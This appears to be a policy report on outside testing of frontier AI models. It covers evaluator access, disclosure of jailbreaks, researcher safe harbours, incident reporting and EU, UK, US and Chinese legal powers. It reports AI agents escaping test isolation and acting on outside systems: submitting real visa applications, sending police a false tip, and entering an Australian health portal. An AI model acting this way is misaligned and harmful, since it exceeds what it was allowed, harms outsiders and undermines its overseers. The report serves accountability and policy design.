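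Separate agreements with each developer could also impose conflicting requirements. AISI tested models from at least two companies on the same ranges, and such conflicts could force it to build a different range for each. Noqta (2026) reports that OpenAI will revisit network access, isolation, credential handling, stop conditions and escalation in high-risk outside tests. A common minimum would let evaluators prepare once and prevent a developer from offering weaker conditions to get a quicker result. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) aims for shared practices that could later inform formal standards, but AISI says it does not want to mandate requirements for developers.

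### When a test harms someone abroad

AISI's incident involved a British government body, models from two American companies and GitHub, a software platform used around the world. AISI notified GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left and contact the affected users. That was a sensible response to failed attempts, but it didn't establish who would have paid if the attempts had succeeded and the malicious code had damaged a hospital in a third country.

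British and American computer-crime laws generally apply to people who enter a system intentionally and without permission, and an evaluator who thought its test was isolated from outside systems would probably lack that intent. A victim could sue for negligence instead, but would have to show which country's courts had jurisdiction and which party had been careless. If the evaluator was a government institute, state immunity might block the claim in a foreign court.

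RUSI's list of contractual controls includes liability waivers for good-faith research. A waiver can settle what a developer and an evaluator owe each other, but it can't take away the rights of anyone who didn't sign it.

An access agreement could make the evaluator the first point of contact for victims, since it runs the environment and can stop the test. The developer and evaluator would then divide the cost according to which duties each had breached. The evaluator would pay more if it had left a connection open, and the developer would pay more if it had concealed a known escape. A small non-profit evaluator that couldn't cover a large claim would need insurance or a guarantee from the developer. A government institute could agree in advance to compensate foreign victims and not to claim immunity.

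Victims also need to hear about an incident quickly, and Anthropic couldn't immediately reach one of the three victims in its case. National cyber agencies could help find the right person. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* credits years of joint operations and intelligence sharing for the strong trust between American and European cyber communities. But these channels were built for attacks by people, and governments are still working out how to use them for incidents that start with an AI agent. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work by the NCSC and AISI on responding to such incidents, and said the government would look at reporting near misses. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) still listed preparing for severe cross-border incidents as a task for international cooperation.

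### Proposals for working together

The idea of bringing the fields together predates these incidents. In July 2022, Georgetown University's technology policy centre CSET and a Stanford programme convened cybersecurity practitioners, AI red-teamers, lawyers and officials. Most participants agreed that researchers who study attacks on AI should work more closely with cybersecurity practitioners, and that both should try extending existing security processes to AI. Organisations that deploy AI would share information about threats, and governments would provide test beds or enable audits.

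The founding of AISI and its American counterpart partly answered the call for government testing. The two fields evidently still weren't collaborating closely enough, because RUSI made much the same recommendation four years later. The workshop was mainly about attacks on AI systems. Its participants saw no need to amend anti-hacking laws to cover those attacks, but that leaves open what should happen when an AI system is the attacker.

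Two of the three proposals Hurel and colleagues make for RUSI's framework are joint workshops or conferences and joint threat modelling. At the workshops or conferences, cybersecurity professionals and AI evaluators would adapt existing security standards. RUSI's taskforce made a start by bringing both groups together in three workshops in late 2025. In the threat modelling, developers, evaluators and cybersecurity experts would work through possible attacks and use the results to revise the matrix. Anthropic's incidents combined a network that wasn't sealed with a task the model couldn't complete. If a joint exercise had covered models as well as human attackers, a security engineer might have asked what would happen under the first condition, and a safety researcher what the model would do under the second.

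The third proposal is for developers to share signs of threats that arise through evaluator access. For instance, if someone misused a contractor's login to reach one company's model, other companies that employed the contractor could check their own accounts. Hurel and colleagues would start with a trial limited to access, preferably run by a coalition wider than the industry. One possible template they suggest is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies coordinate against terrorist content.

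Public disclosure has already helped with this. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its transcripts, and Anthropic later used published details of OpenAI's incident in its simulations. But Anthropic's earliest case was already six months old when it did the search, and a standing exchange of near misses might have prompted it sooner. The NCSC worked more directly with AISI by helping with its new controls, though this came after an incident and within a single government.

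The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* is an industry effort to agree on threat models, evaluations, safeguards and the levels of cyber capability that should trigger action. Member companies work with outside experts in fields such as network security and incident response. The Forum doesn't give target dates, so outsiders can't easily judge its progress. Its members know their models best and can adopt a common practice quickly, but they would be setting the thresholds for their own products. Evaluators and security agencies should therefore be able to comment on the thresholds before companies rely on them.

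### Secrecy and influence

Working with security experts may make it harder for safety researchers to publish. The Forum reviews all material from its cyber workstream before publication, because a paper on a threat can help someone carry it out. Anthropic planned to release only one transcript from its first three incidents, with light redactions, to protect the organisations affected. Outsiders need transcripts to check a company's account, and Anthropic's account changed between July and September.

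However, security work can allow public disclosure. AISI published its report, including its own mistakes, a week after detecting the incident, and the NCSC's technology chief commented publicly. Security researchers have long published flaws after giving the owner time to fix them. An agreement could let a security reviewer withhold attack instructions or a victim's identity for a fixed period, but not the fact that an incident happened or the evaluator's conclusions about the model.

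Loss of influence is harder to prevent by contract. Security agencies have classified information, legal authority and long-standing relationships with ministers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a "securitized landscape" around AISI. If the institute's access to models comes to depend on its usefulness to national security, research on models that deceive their users may receive less support than research on models that can attack a power station. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, reflects the agency's natural priority.

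There is some evidence against this fear. Britain's October plans explicitly cover the risk that autonomous systems evade human oversight, long a concern mainly of AI safety researchers. Security experts also don't always side with governments that want tighter restrictions. When the United States restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, more than 100 senior cyber experts from America and allied countries called on it to lift the restrictions. But they wanted to use the models for defence, so they may be less ready to support a safety researcher's access to a model's internals.

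Joint teams could protect both sides by dividing authority over each evaluation. The security lead could stop any run that threatened outsiders, without needing the researchers' agreement. The safety lead would decide which tests of deception or sabotage to include, and could publish the conclusions even if the security lead considered them unimportant. Those tests should have their own budget, because a safety lead who couldn't pay for them would have little authority.

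## How findings are reported, and how researchers are protected

A joint team that finds a serious flaw in a model has to decide whom to tell, how much to say and when to publish. Software security has long used coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed period. Several proposals would extend this practice to AI models. The practice suits some findings better than others, and a researcher who follows it carefully can still lose an account or break the law.

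### Coordinated disclosure in software

Suppose a researcher notices that changing a number in a web address reveals other patients' records in a hospital booking system. Disclosure usually has four steps:

1. **Private report.** The researcher tells the company that makes the software what the flaw is and how to reproduce it. If the company doesn't answer, or several companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator can pass the report on. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988.
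2. **Triage.** The company reproduces the flaw, works out which versions have it and decides how urgent it is.
3. **Fix.** The company corrects the code and releases an update. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret, under an embargo that typically lasts a few months at most. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days even if there is no update.
4. **Publication.** The company, the coordinator or the researcher describes the flaw, so that customers know to install the update and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

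The deadline gives the researcher some leverage, because the company knows that ignoring the flaw won't keep it secret. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes this arrangement as a compromise that researchers and software companies reached only after a long struggle. It depends on the finder knowing which company to tell, and on that company being able to make a lasting fix.

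### Three findings about AI

A leaked credential fits the usual disclosure routine almost perfectly. If an evaluator finds a key to a developer's internal server in a public code repository, the evaluator has only one company to tell, and that company can cancel the key within minutes. Publication is different because customers have no update to install. They mainly need to know whether anyone used the key before it was cancelled, and only the company's logs can show that. The evaluator also has to avoid trying the key, even to check that it works, because logging in with it could be a crime.

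Reporting a jailbreak that works on several companies' models differs from reporting a software flaw at the first step, the private report. No single company can fix the jailbreak everywhere, so the finder has to report it to each one, and a leak from any of them would put the others at risk. Longpre and Appel note in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones.

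The later steps are harder too. A model may refuse a prompt nine times and answer it the tenth, so a company that tries it once or twice may conclude that the report is wrong. A fix may also miss reworded versions of the prompt. Google has said that disclosure programmes aren't the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right about different jailbreaks. A fixed deadline for publication still makes sense if the published version leaves out the working prompt.

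When no patch can remove a dangerous capability, the reporting process differs from the usual one at the fixing stage. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that this worm changed its strategy as it spread. The developers of those models can't recall the copies people already have, whereas the developer of a closed model can at least restrict access.

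The useful response to such a finding therefore happens mostly outside the AI company. Hospitals can divide up their networks to slow a worm, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders more carefully. An embargo can give them time to prepare, but there is no update whose release would end it. Because defenders will never all be ready, someone has to decide when they have had long enough.

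### Where researchers can report flaws today

Many AI companies give researchers no obvious place to send a report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It classed 17% as proactive, meaning that the company stated which reports about AI it would accept. Another 44% were silent, meaning that their policies didn't mention AI flaws. The remaining 39%, or about 103 companies, were restrictive: they either rejected reports about AI or had no channel for reports of any kind. The main problem in the restrictive group is the lack of any channel, since 96 companies had none and only about seven would have had one but rejected AI reports.

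The proactive companies were typically model providers, but a proactive company can still make clear that it doesn't want reports of some flaws. Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) was in scope 90% of the time, and prompt injection (hijacking a model with hidden instructions) 71%, but jailbreaking only 27%. Companies are most receptive to flaws that resemble ordinary security problems or threaten their own property.

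Barton-Cooper and Gleave found much the same among frontier developers. They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explicitly exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants need the company's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem.

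These non-disclosure agreements can prevent a researcher from warning a second company that has the same problem. Anthropic has shown that a developer can operate with less secrecy. After the US government reportedly forced a suspension of access to its Claude Fable 5 model over a jailbreak, the company opened a channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the jailbreak to other affected companies. The channel doesn't pay researchers, and it doesn't cover jailbreaks related to biological or chemical weapons.

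Even researchers willing to report their findings face a lot of paperwork. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. AI researchers were often unaware of existing channels, and were less aware than software security experts of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

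### Proposals for reporting flaws

Longpre and Appel's article summarises *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 specialists in computing, law, security and policy. The paper proposes a standard AI flaw report, legal protection for researchers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone the flaw affects. A standard report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report should also include how often the bad answer appears. Knowing the frequency would help with triage, because a prompt that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 attempts needs a faster response than one that succeeds in three, unless three successes would be enough to cause a disaster.

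The centre would also set the embargo and handle requests to extend it. It could share findings first with the developer, companies that build products on the model, the sites that host it and government agencies, and later with the public. A researcher working alone would struggle to identify all the recipients, because companies often use a model in a product without saying so.

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this system. It is a free reporting tool with six required fields, and it can send a single report to several developers, coordinators and databases. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts, nine of them from AI developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it a concrete first step but note that its success depends on developers choosing to engage.

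An older proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), suggested that Congress appoint a coordinator within the US government to receive evidence of dangerous capabilities from developers and other finders. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", mainly agencies responsible for a particular risk, before the information became public. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer discovers that an unreleased model is good at cyberattacks, and the government uses that ability to strengthen critical infrastructure before the model is released. The plan gives defenders time to prepare, whereas software disclosure gives a vendor time to fix a flaw. This is the right change for capabilities that no one can patch.

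The plan also had gaps. The experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed repeatedly complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which could lead companies to report too little or more than the coordinator could handle. The plan would also have informed the American government, though other countries share the risks. It built on reporting requirements in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

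Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check who submitters are, grade reports against a published standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund that developers support, and release figures on how quickly each company fixed its models. In the meantime, they want developers to narrow their non-disclosure agreements. Researchers would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but could tell governments and other affected developers. They could also describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes.

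Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and both have had frustrating experiences with companies, so they aren't neutral. But the contract terms they criticise are real, and Anthropic's open channel suggests that at least one developer considers broad secrecy unnecessary. The clearinghouse would be a tempting target because it would hold working jailbreaks for many of the world's most capable models. It would need security as good as a developer's, and it should delete full prompts once companies have dealt with them.

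### What a safe harbour can promise

Researchers can break a company's rules by looking for flaws, even if they report the flaws properly. Testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent requires asking it, which terms of use generally forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and others, 2024) proposes that companies make a legal promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for such work. The technical promise may matter more day to day, since an automated system can lock a researcher out long before lawyers are involved.

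In 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced standard terms for legally protecting AI researchers. Companies that adopt its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor agree to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. They also agree to grant limited exemptions from their terms of use and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. Researchers would want to know whether "support" means only a letter confirming permission or includes a legal defence, which costs much more.

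The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If a researcher tests whether an AI assistant can be tricked into forwarding private emails, the company can give permission to attack the assistant, but not the email provider's servers or a stranger's inbox. The promise also doesn't stop outsiders from suing if a test harms them.

A company can't stop prosecutors from charging a researcher, but its permission helps because hacking offences usually depend on access being unauthorised. Some other offences don't depend on permission. In many countries, possessing sexual images of children is a crime whatever the reason, so a researcher who gets a model to produce one could commit an offence by saving it as evidence. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed gave guidance on this. A safe harbour should include instructions to stop the test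 and describe the result without attaching it.

### One researcher under three countries' laws

A single test can fall under several countries' computer-misuse laws. If a researcher in Brussels tests an American company's model on servers near London without a safe harbour, Belgian law applies because of where the researcher is, and British law because of where the servers are. American law may apply too, since it can reach foreign computers whose use affects American commerce.

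The researcher sends jailbreak prompts through a paid account. The model outputs a key to one of the company's private databases, and the researcher logs in with it to see whether it works.

| | Jailbreak prompts | Logging in with the key | Protection for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Probably lawful, since the Supreme Court's 2021 *Van Buren* decision focused on whether people enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them | Probably an offence | Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue |
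| United Kingdom: Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Less certain, because consent must cover the kind of access in question | Probably an offence, even if the researcher copies nothing | Parliament passed the Act without a defence for research |
| Belgium: criminal law and the rules on reporting vulnerabilities | Uncertain if the company's terms forbid them | Possibly lawful, if it was necessary to confirm the flaw | Since 2023 the law has protected researchers who meet certain conditions |

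Belgium offers the clearest protection in this example, but it comes with obligations. The researcher must have no intent to harm, do no more than necessary, and promptly tell both the company and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, a government agency. The researcher also needs the centre's agreement to publish. The law concerns vulnerabilities in computer systems. A leaked key clearly qualifies, but it's doubtful whether the fact that a model will explain a nerve agent does. The American policy has a similar weakness, because it covers research into security flaws.

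Belgian protection also applies only under Belgian law. A British prosecutor could still bring a case over the login, and the American company could sue in the United States. The researcher would be safest with written permission from the company, naming the systems and covering the countries where they run. Governments could help by agreeing not to prosecute evaluators who follow a common disclosure standard, wherever the server is.

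These laws are hard to apply to AI agents because they generally depend on a person's intent. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that it is unclear who is responsible when an AI system acts by itself. The researcher who deliberately tried one key could therefore be easier to prosecute than a company whose agent broke into a database unprompted.

### The American duty to report incidents

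On 9 October 2026, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. In its full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the task force said "This notification and remediation process is not optional," but gave no penalties or means of enforcement.

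The immediate cause was a report from Anthropic about a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form during testing. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 visa applications over two separate months. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

A court would have little to enforce under the new policy, because no federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents, according to Fischer and Presta. A company that relies on government contracts or goodwill may comply anyway. The task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It did assign Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to build a system through which developers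 would report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

Federal agencies published more detailed, voluntary guidance the next day. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance distinguishes a cyber incident, in which someone attacks a computer system, from a control incident, in which an AI agent crosses a boundary without being instructed to. A control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and the guidance also provides for reports of near misses. A jailbreak is not primarily a control incident, because a person directs the misbehaviour. An evaluator's finding could therefore belong in Michael's system but fall outside the guidance.

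"Immediately" also needs a starting point. In July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The company detected it in late September, and the police learned it was false in early October. Anthropic was fairly quick once it discovered the tip, but the police had by then had it for more than two months. A deadline that runs only from discovery gives a company with poor monitoring more time, so the rule should also require companies to search their records regularly.

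Some states have binding rules. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. All three states define an incident narrowly, and Fischer and Presta say no escape by an AI agent has clearly qualified so far.

Reporting can also expose a company to lawsuits, because plaintiffs can use a frank account of what its engineers knew. A Trump administration memo dated 7 December gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats and propose ways to reduce the liability that can follow (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Companies would still have to fix the flaws they report. The protection, which the memo calls a safe harbour, is for companies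 that report incidents and has no obvious benefit for an independent researcher who finds a flaw in one of their models.

### Which government should hear first

In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this nearly three months later, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI had known for a month and eventually sent an email to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation.

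In an incident like the Australian one, the victim and the victim's government should hear first. If an outsider made the discovery, the developer should hear at the same time. The developer's home government can hear soon afterwards. Reporting to Washington first would not have helped Australia much, because the affected system was in Australia and its operators were the people who could secure it.

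Researchers who find a jailbreak should tell the developers first, since only they can change the safeguards. Governments could receive a short notice of which models are affected and how serious the problem is, without the working prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would notify developers and governments at the same time. This protects well against companies that fail to act on reports, and it doesn't require giving every government the dangerous details.

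The hardest case is a capability that threatens many countries and that nobody can patch. The developer's home government has a strong claim to hear first, because it has legal power over the company and may be able to delay a release. But it could also use an early warning to carry out attacks. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and Western security experts worry that Chinese intelligence services use the reports before anyone has fixed the flaws. Other governments could reasonably worry that American agencies would do the same. When the evaluator is a government institute, such as AISI, its own government will hear first regardless of the rule.

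Telling everyone at once increases the risk of a leak. If, for illustration, each government had an independent 2% chance of leaking the details, telling five would carry about a 10% chance of a leak, and telling 20 about 33%. This is a reason to share the warning more widely than the attack method. All affected governments could learn on the same day that a model makes a certain kind of attack easier, and what their hospitals or power companies should do about it. The method could go only to the few technical agencies that need it to develop defences, including at least one outside the developer's home country.

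Before testing starts, an access agreement should name a contact in each country likely to be affected, set a deadline for the first warning, and let the evaluator send that warning if the developer doesn't. Without the last provision, an evaluator bound by a confidentiality clause might have to choose between breaking its contract and leaving another country exposed.

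## Which governments can require access

An access agreement can name contacts and set deadlines, but it takes effect only if the developer signs it. Developers can often decline outside testing, and only some governments can overrule them.

A law can give a government the power to demand access, which lets it test a model, or appoint experts to test it, even if the developer objects. A law can also require the developer to arrange an outside evaluation, though the developer then usually chooses the evaluator. Most outside tests of frontier models so far have depended on a company's promise of access, which the company can withdraw, rather than on either kind of law.

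| | Power to demand access | Duty to arrange outside evaluation | Voluntary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, for general-purpose models, since August 2026 | Not in the AI Act itself; companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to it | Companies can offer access without a demand |
| UK | None for AISI | None | Agreements between AISI and developers |
| US, federal | None in the 2026 executive order | None | The order's testing framework, CAISI's agreements, the White House accord |
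| US, states | Mostly reporting duties instead | Illinois: annual audits from 2028 | California designates organisations that developers may use |
| China | Yes, for services offered to the public | A security assessment, which the company may do itself | Some companies publish their models' weights |

### The EU's power to evaluate

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model on either of two grounds. The Office can check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Nothing in the article requires a model to pass a test before release. An evaluation would go roughly like this:

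1. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states.
2. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
3. The Commission requests access. It has to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for refusing.
4. The developer provides access, and the Office or its appointed experts test the model.

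The article names only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission specified what these could include in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July. It can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can also ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. The request must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify requesting the weights to answer a question that a few thousand prompts could settle.

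The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Evaluators who rely on voluntary access often lack this protection for their test questions.

When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must assess the expert's information security and consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can submit reasoned objections but has no veto, so it has much less control over the choice than if it hired the evaluator itself.

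Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

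The power applied from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed other parts of the Act that year, but the European Commission's *Article 92* page shows no change to this article in the consolidated text as of 27 July.

The power's reach before a general release is less clear. The Act covers companies that place models on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only in its American offices. A limited release to European customers probably counts, because the Act's definition of placing a model on the market includes supplying it for commercial use, whether or not anyone pays.

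The question came up in May 2026, when EU institutions had no access to Mythos. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the EU would ensure it got access "if needed" once enforcement began. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, was more cautious and said her office's jurisdiction depended on Anthropic operating in the EU. In June, before the Article 92 power applied, the EU negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, according to the German Marshall Fund. The approaching deadline may have helped, but the agreement did not test that power.

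The AI Office also needs people who can use the access. LaCasse cites an April Politico report in which AI Office officials described the office as understaffed. The office can demand a frontier model's weights, but if few of its staff can analyse them, it will depend heavily on the experts it appoints.

### What the Code adds

The Act's evaluation duty doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. But companies that sign the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release, in addition to their own tests.

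The Code lets a signatory skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions for comparison. The second is when the signatory searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk estimates.

The exception for similar models is sensible for minor updates, since repeating a month of tests after a small change would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But the developer is the first to judge whether the models are similar, and it relies largely on its own test results. If those tests missed a new ability, the developer could use them to conclude that no outside evaluation is needed. The exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator should apply less often as the number of evaluators grows, provided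 that companies don't set terms so restrictive that no qualified evaluator will accept them.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to train on the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. A company can normally delay publication of findings by no more than 30 business days, which is much better for evaluators than a contract that lets the developer withhold approval indefinitely. The exception for similar models also applies after release.

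Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that its evaluations are adequate. A signatory that breaks the Code doesn't face a separate fine, but the Commission can consider its commitments when setting a fine under the Act. The Code is therefore stronger than an ordinary promise, but weaker than a law requiring outside evaluation of every frontier model would be.

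### Britain and the United States

AISI still depends on developers' goodwill, and changing that would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. Until then, AISI has to make its testing useful enough that companies want it, and hope that their home governments don't object. A British legal power to require access would also be of limited use against a company with few assets or customers in Britain, which could withdraw its product rather than comply.

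The US federal government has also chosen a voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), required agencies to design a framework within 60 days of 2 June. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's cyber abilities pass a classified threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

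The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval before release. Its threshold depends only on cyber ability, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might not meet it.

A developer may find it harder to refuse than the order suggests. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and claims that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified grounds. When Conner wrote in October, the government still had not published the framework, so outsiders could not check which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The government also has other compulsory powers, and in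 June it used export controls to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models.

CAISI has the weaker position in this system. Its 2024 memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to new models before and after release, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* in Communications of the ACM. But the 2026 order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and only a consulting role to NIST, CAISI's parent. A developer with a good relationship with CAISI could still need a separate arrangement with the NSA.

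State laws rely mainly on publication and reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, to state how much outside evaluators were involved. A company can comply by stating that none were. ARI points out that the state laws don't guarantee adequate frameworks. Illinois is the exception because it requires annual audits, but an audit of whether a company follows its own framework may not involve testing a model.

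Congress could override some of these laws. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a bipartisan draft from mid-2026 that would create federal rules and temporarily pre-empt some state laws. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was still at an impasse at the end of September and that President Trump opposed federal legislation.

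The main proposals for a federal mandate differ over who should do the testing. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the proposed FRONTIER Act would create a profession of independent verifiers, whose findings insurers could use to price catastrophic risk. ARI would start with government examiners because it thinks no healthy market of verifiers exists. Its plan covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Private verifiers could later take over much of the work, but the government would always do some examinations itself and judge whether a developer's standards were adequate.

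ARI's sequence is more realistic because so few people do this work. A government that examines models also keeps the skills to check the verifiers it accredits. The plan would do less for other countries, whose governments would have to trust American examiners or arrange their own access.

### China's security assessments

China requires assessments by law, but for a different purpose from most Western frontier testing. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if its public service could shape opinion or mobilise people. The company can run the assessment itself or hire a third party.

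A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee explains what to test. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions in a separate set that it ought to refuse. These tests measure what a chatbot tells the public. They would not show whether a model could break into a network over several hours, so passing them is weak evidence about the dangers that AISI and METR study.

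Regulators can inspect a service, and the company then has to explain its training data and algorithms and provide technical help. The Measures give foreign evaluators no role in these inspections, but they can still test Chinese models whose weights are public. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reports that CAISI tested a model from DeepSeek, which releases its weights. Evaluators who rely on public weights get a model only after release and without the developer's own test results.

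### What companies promised in 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
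- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by then. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

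The accord is also vague about what an auditor will see. An accounting firm could audit a company without ever prompting its model, by confirming that the company has a monitoring system and that someone reads its alerts. Such an audit would provide no new evidence about what the model can do.

Some companies had made stronger promises earlier in September to embed independent evaluators. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked every frontier developer to embed several organisations with different expertise, give them full editorial control, and choose only evaluators that have no other significant business with the company.

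Anthropic has done the most to carry out its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and with the consultancy Accenture. Accenture sells services built on Claude, so it may not meet the letter's condition on other business.

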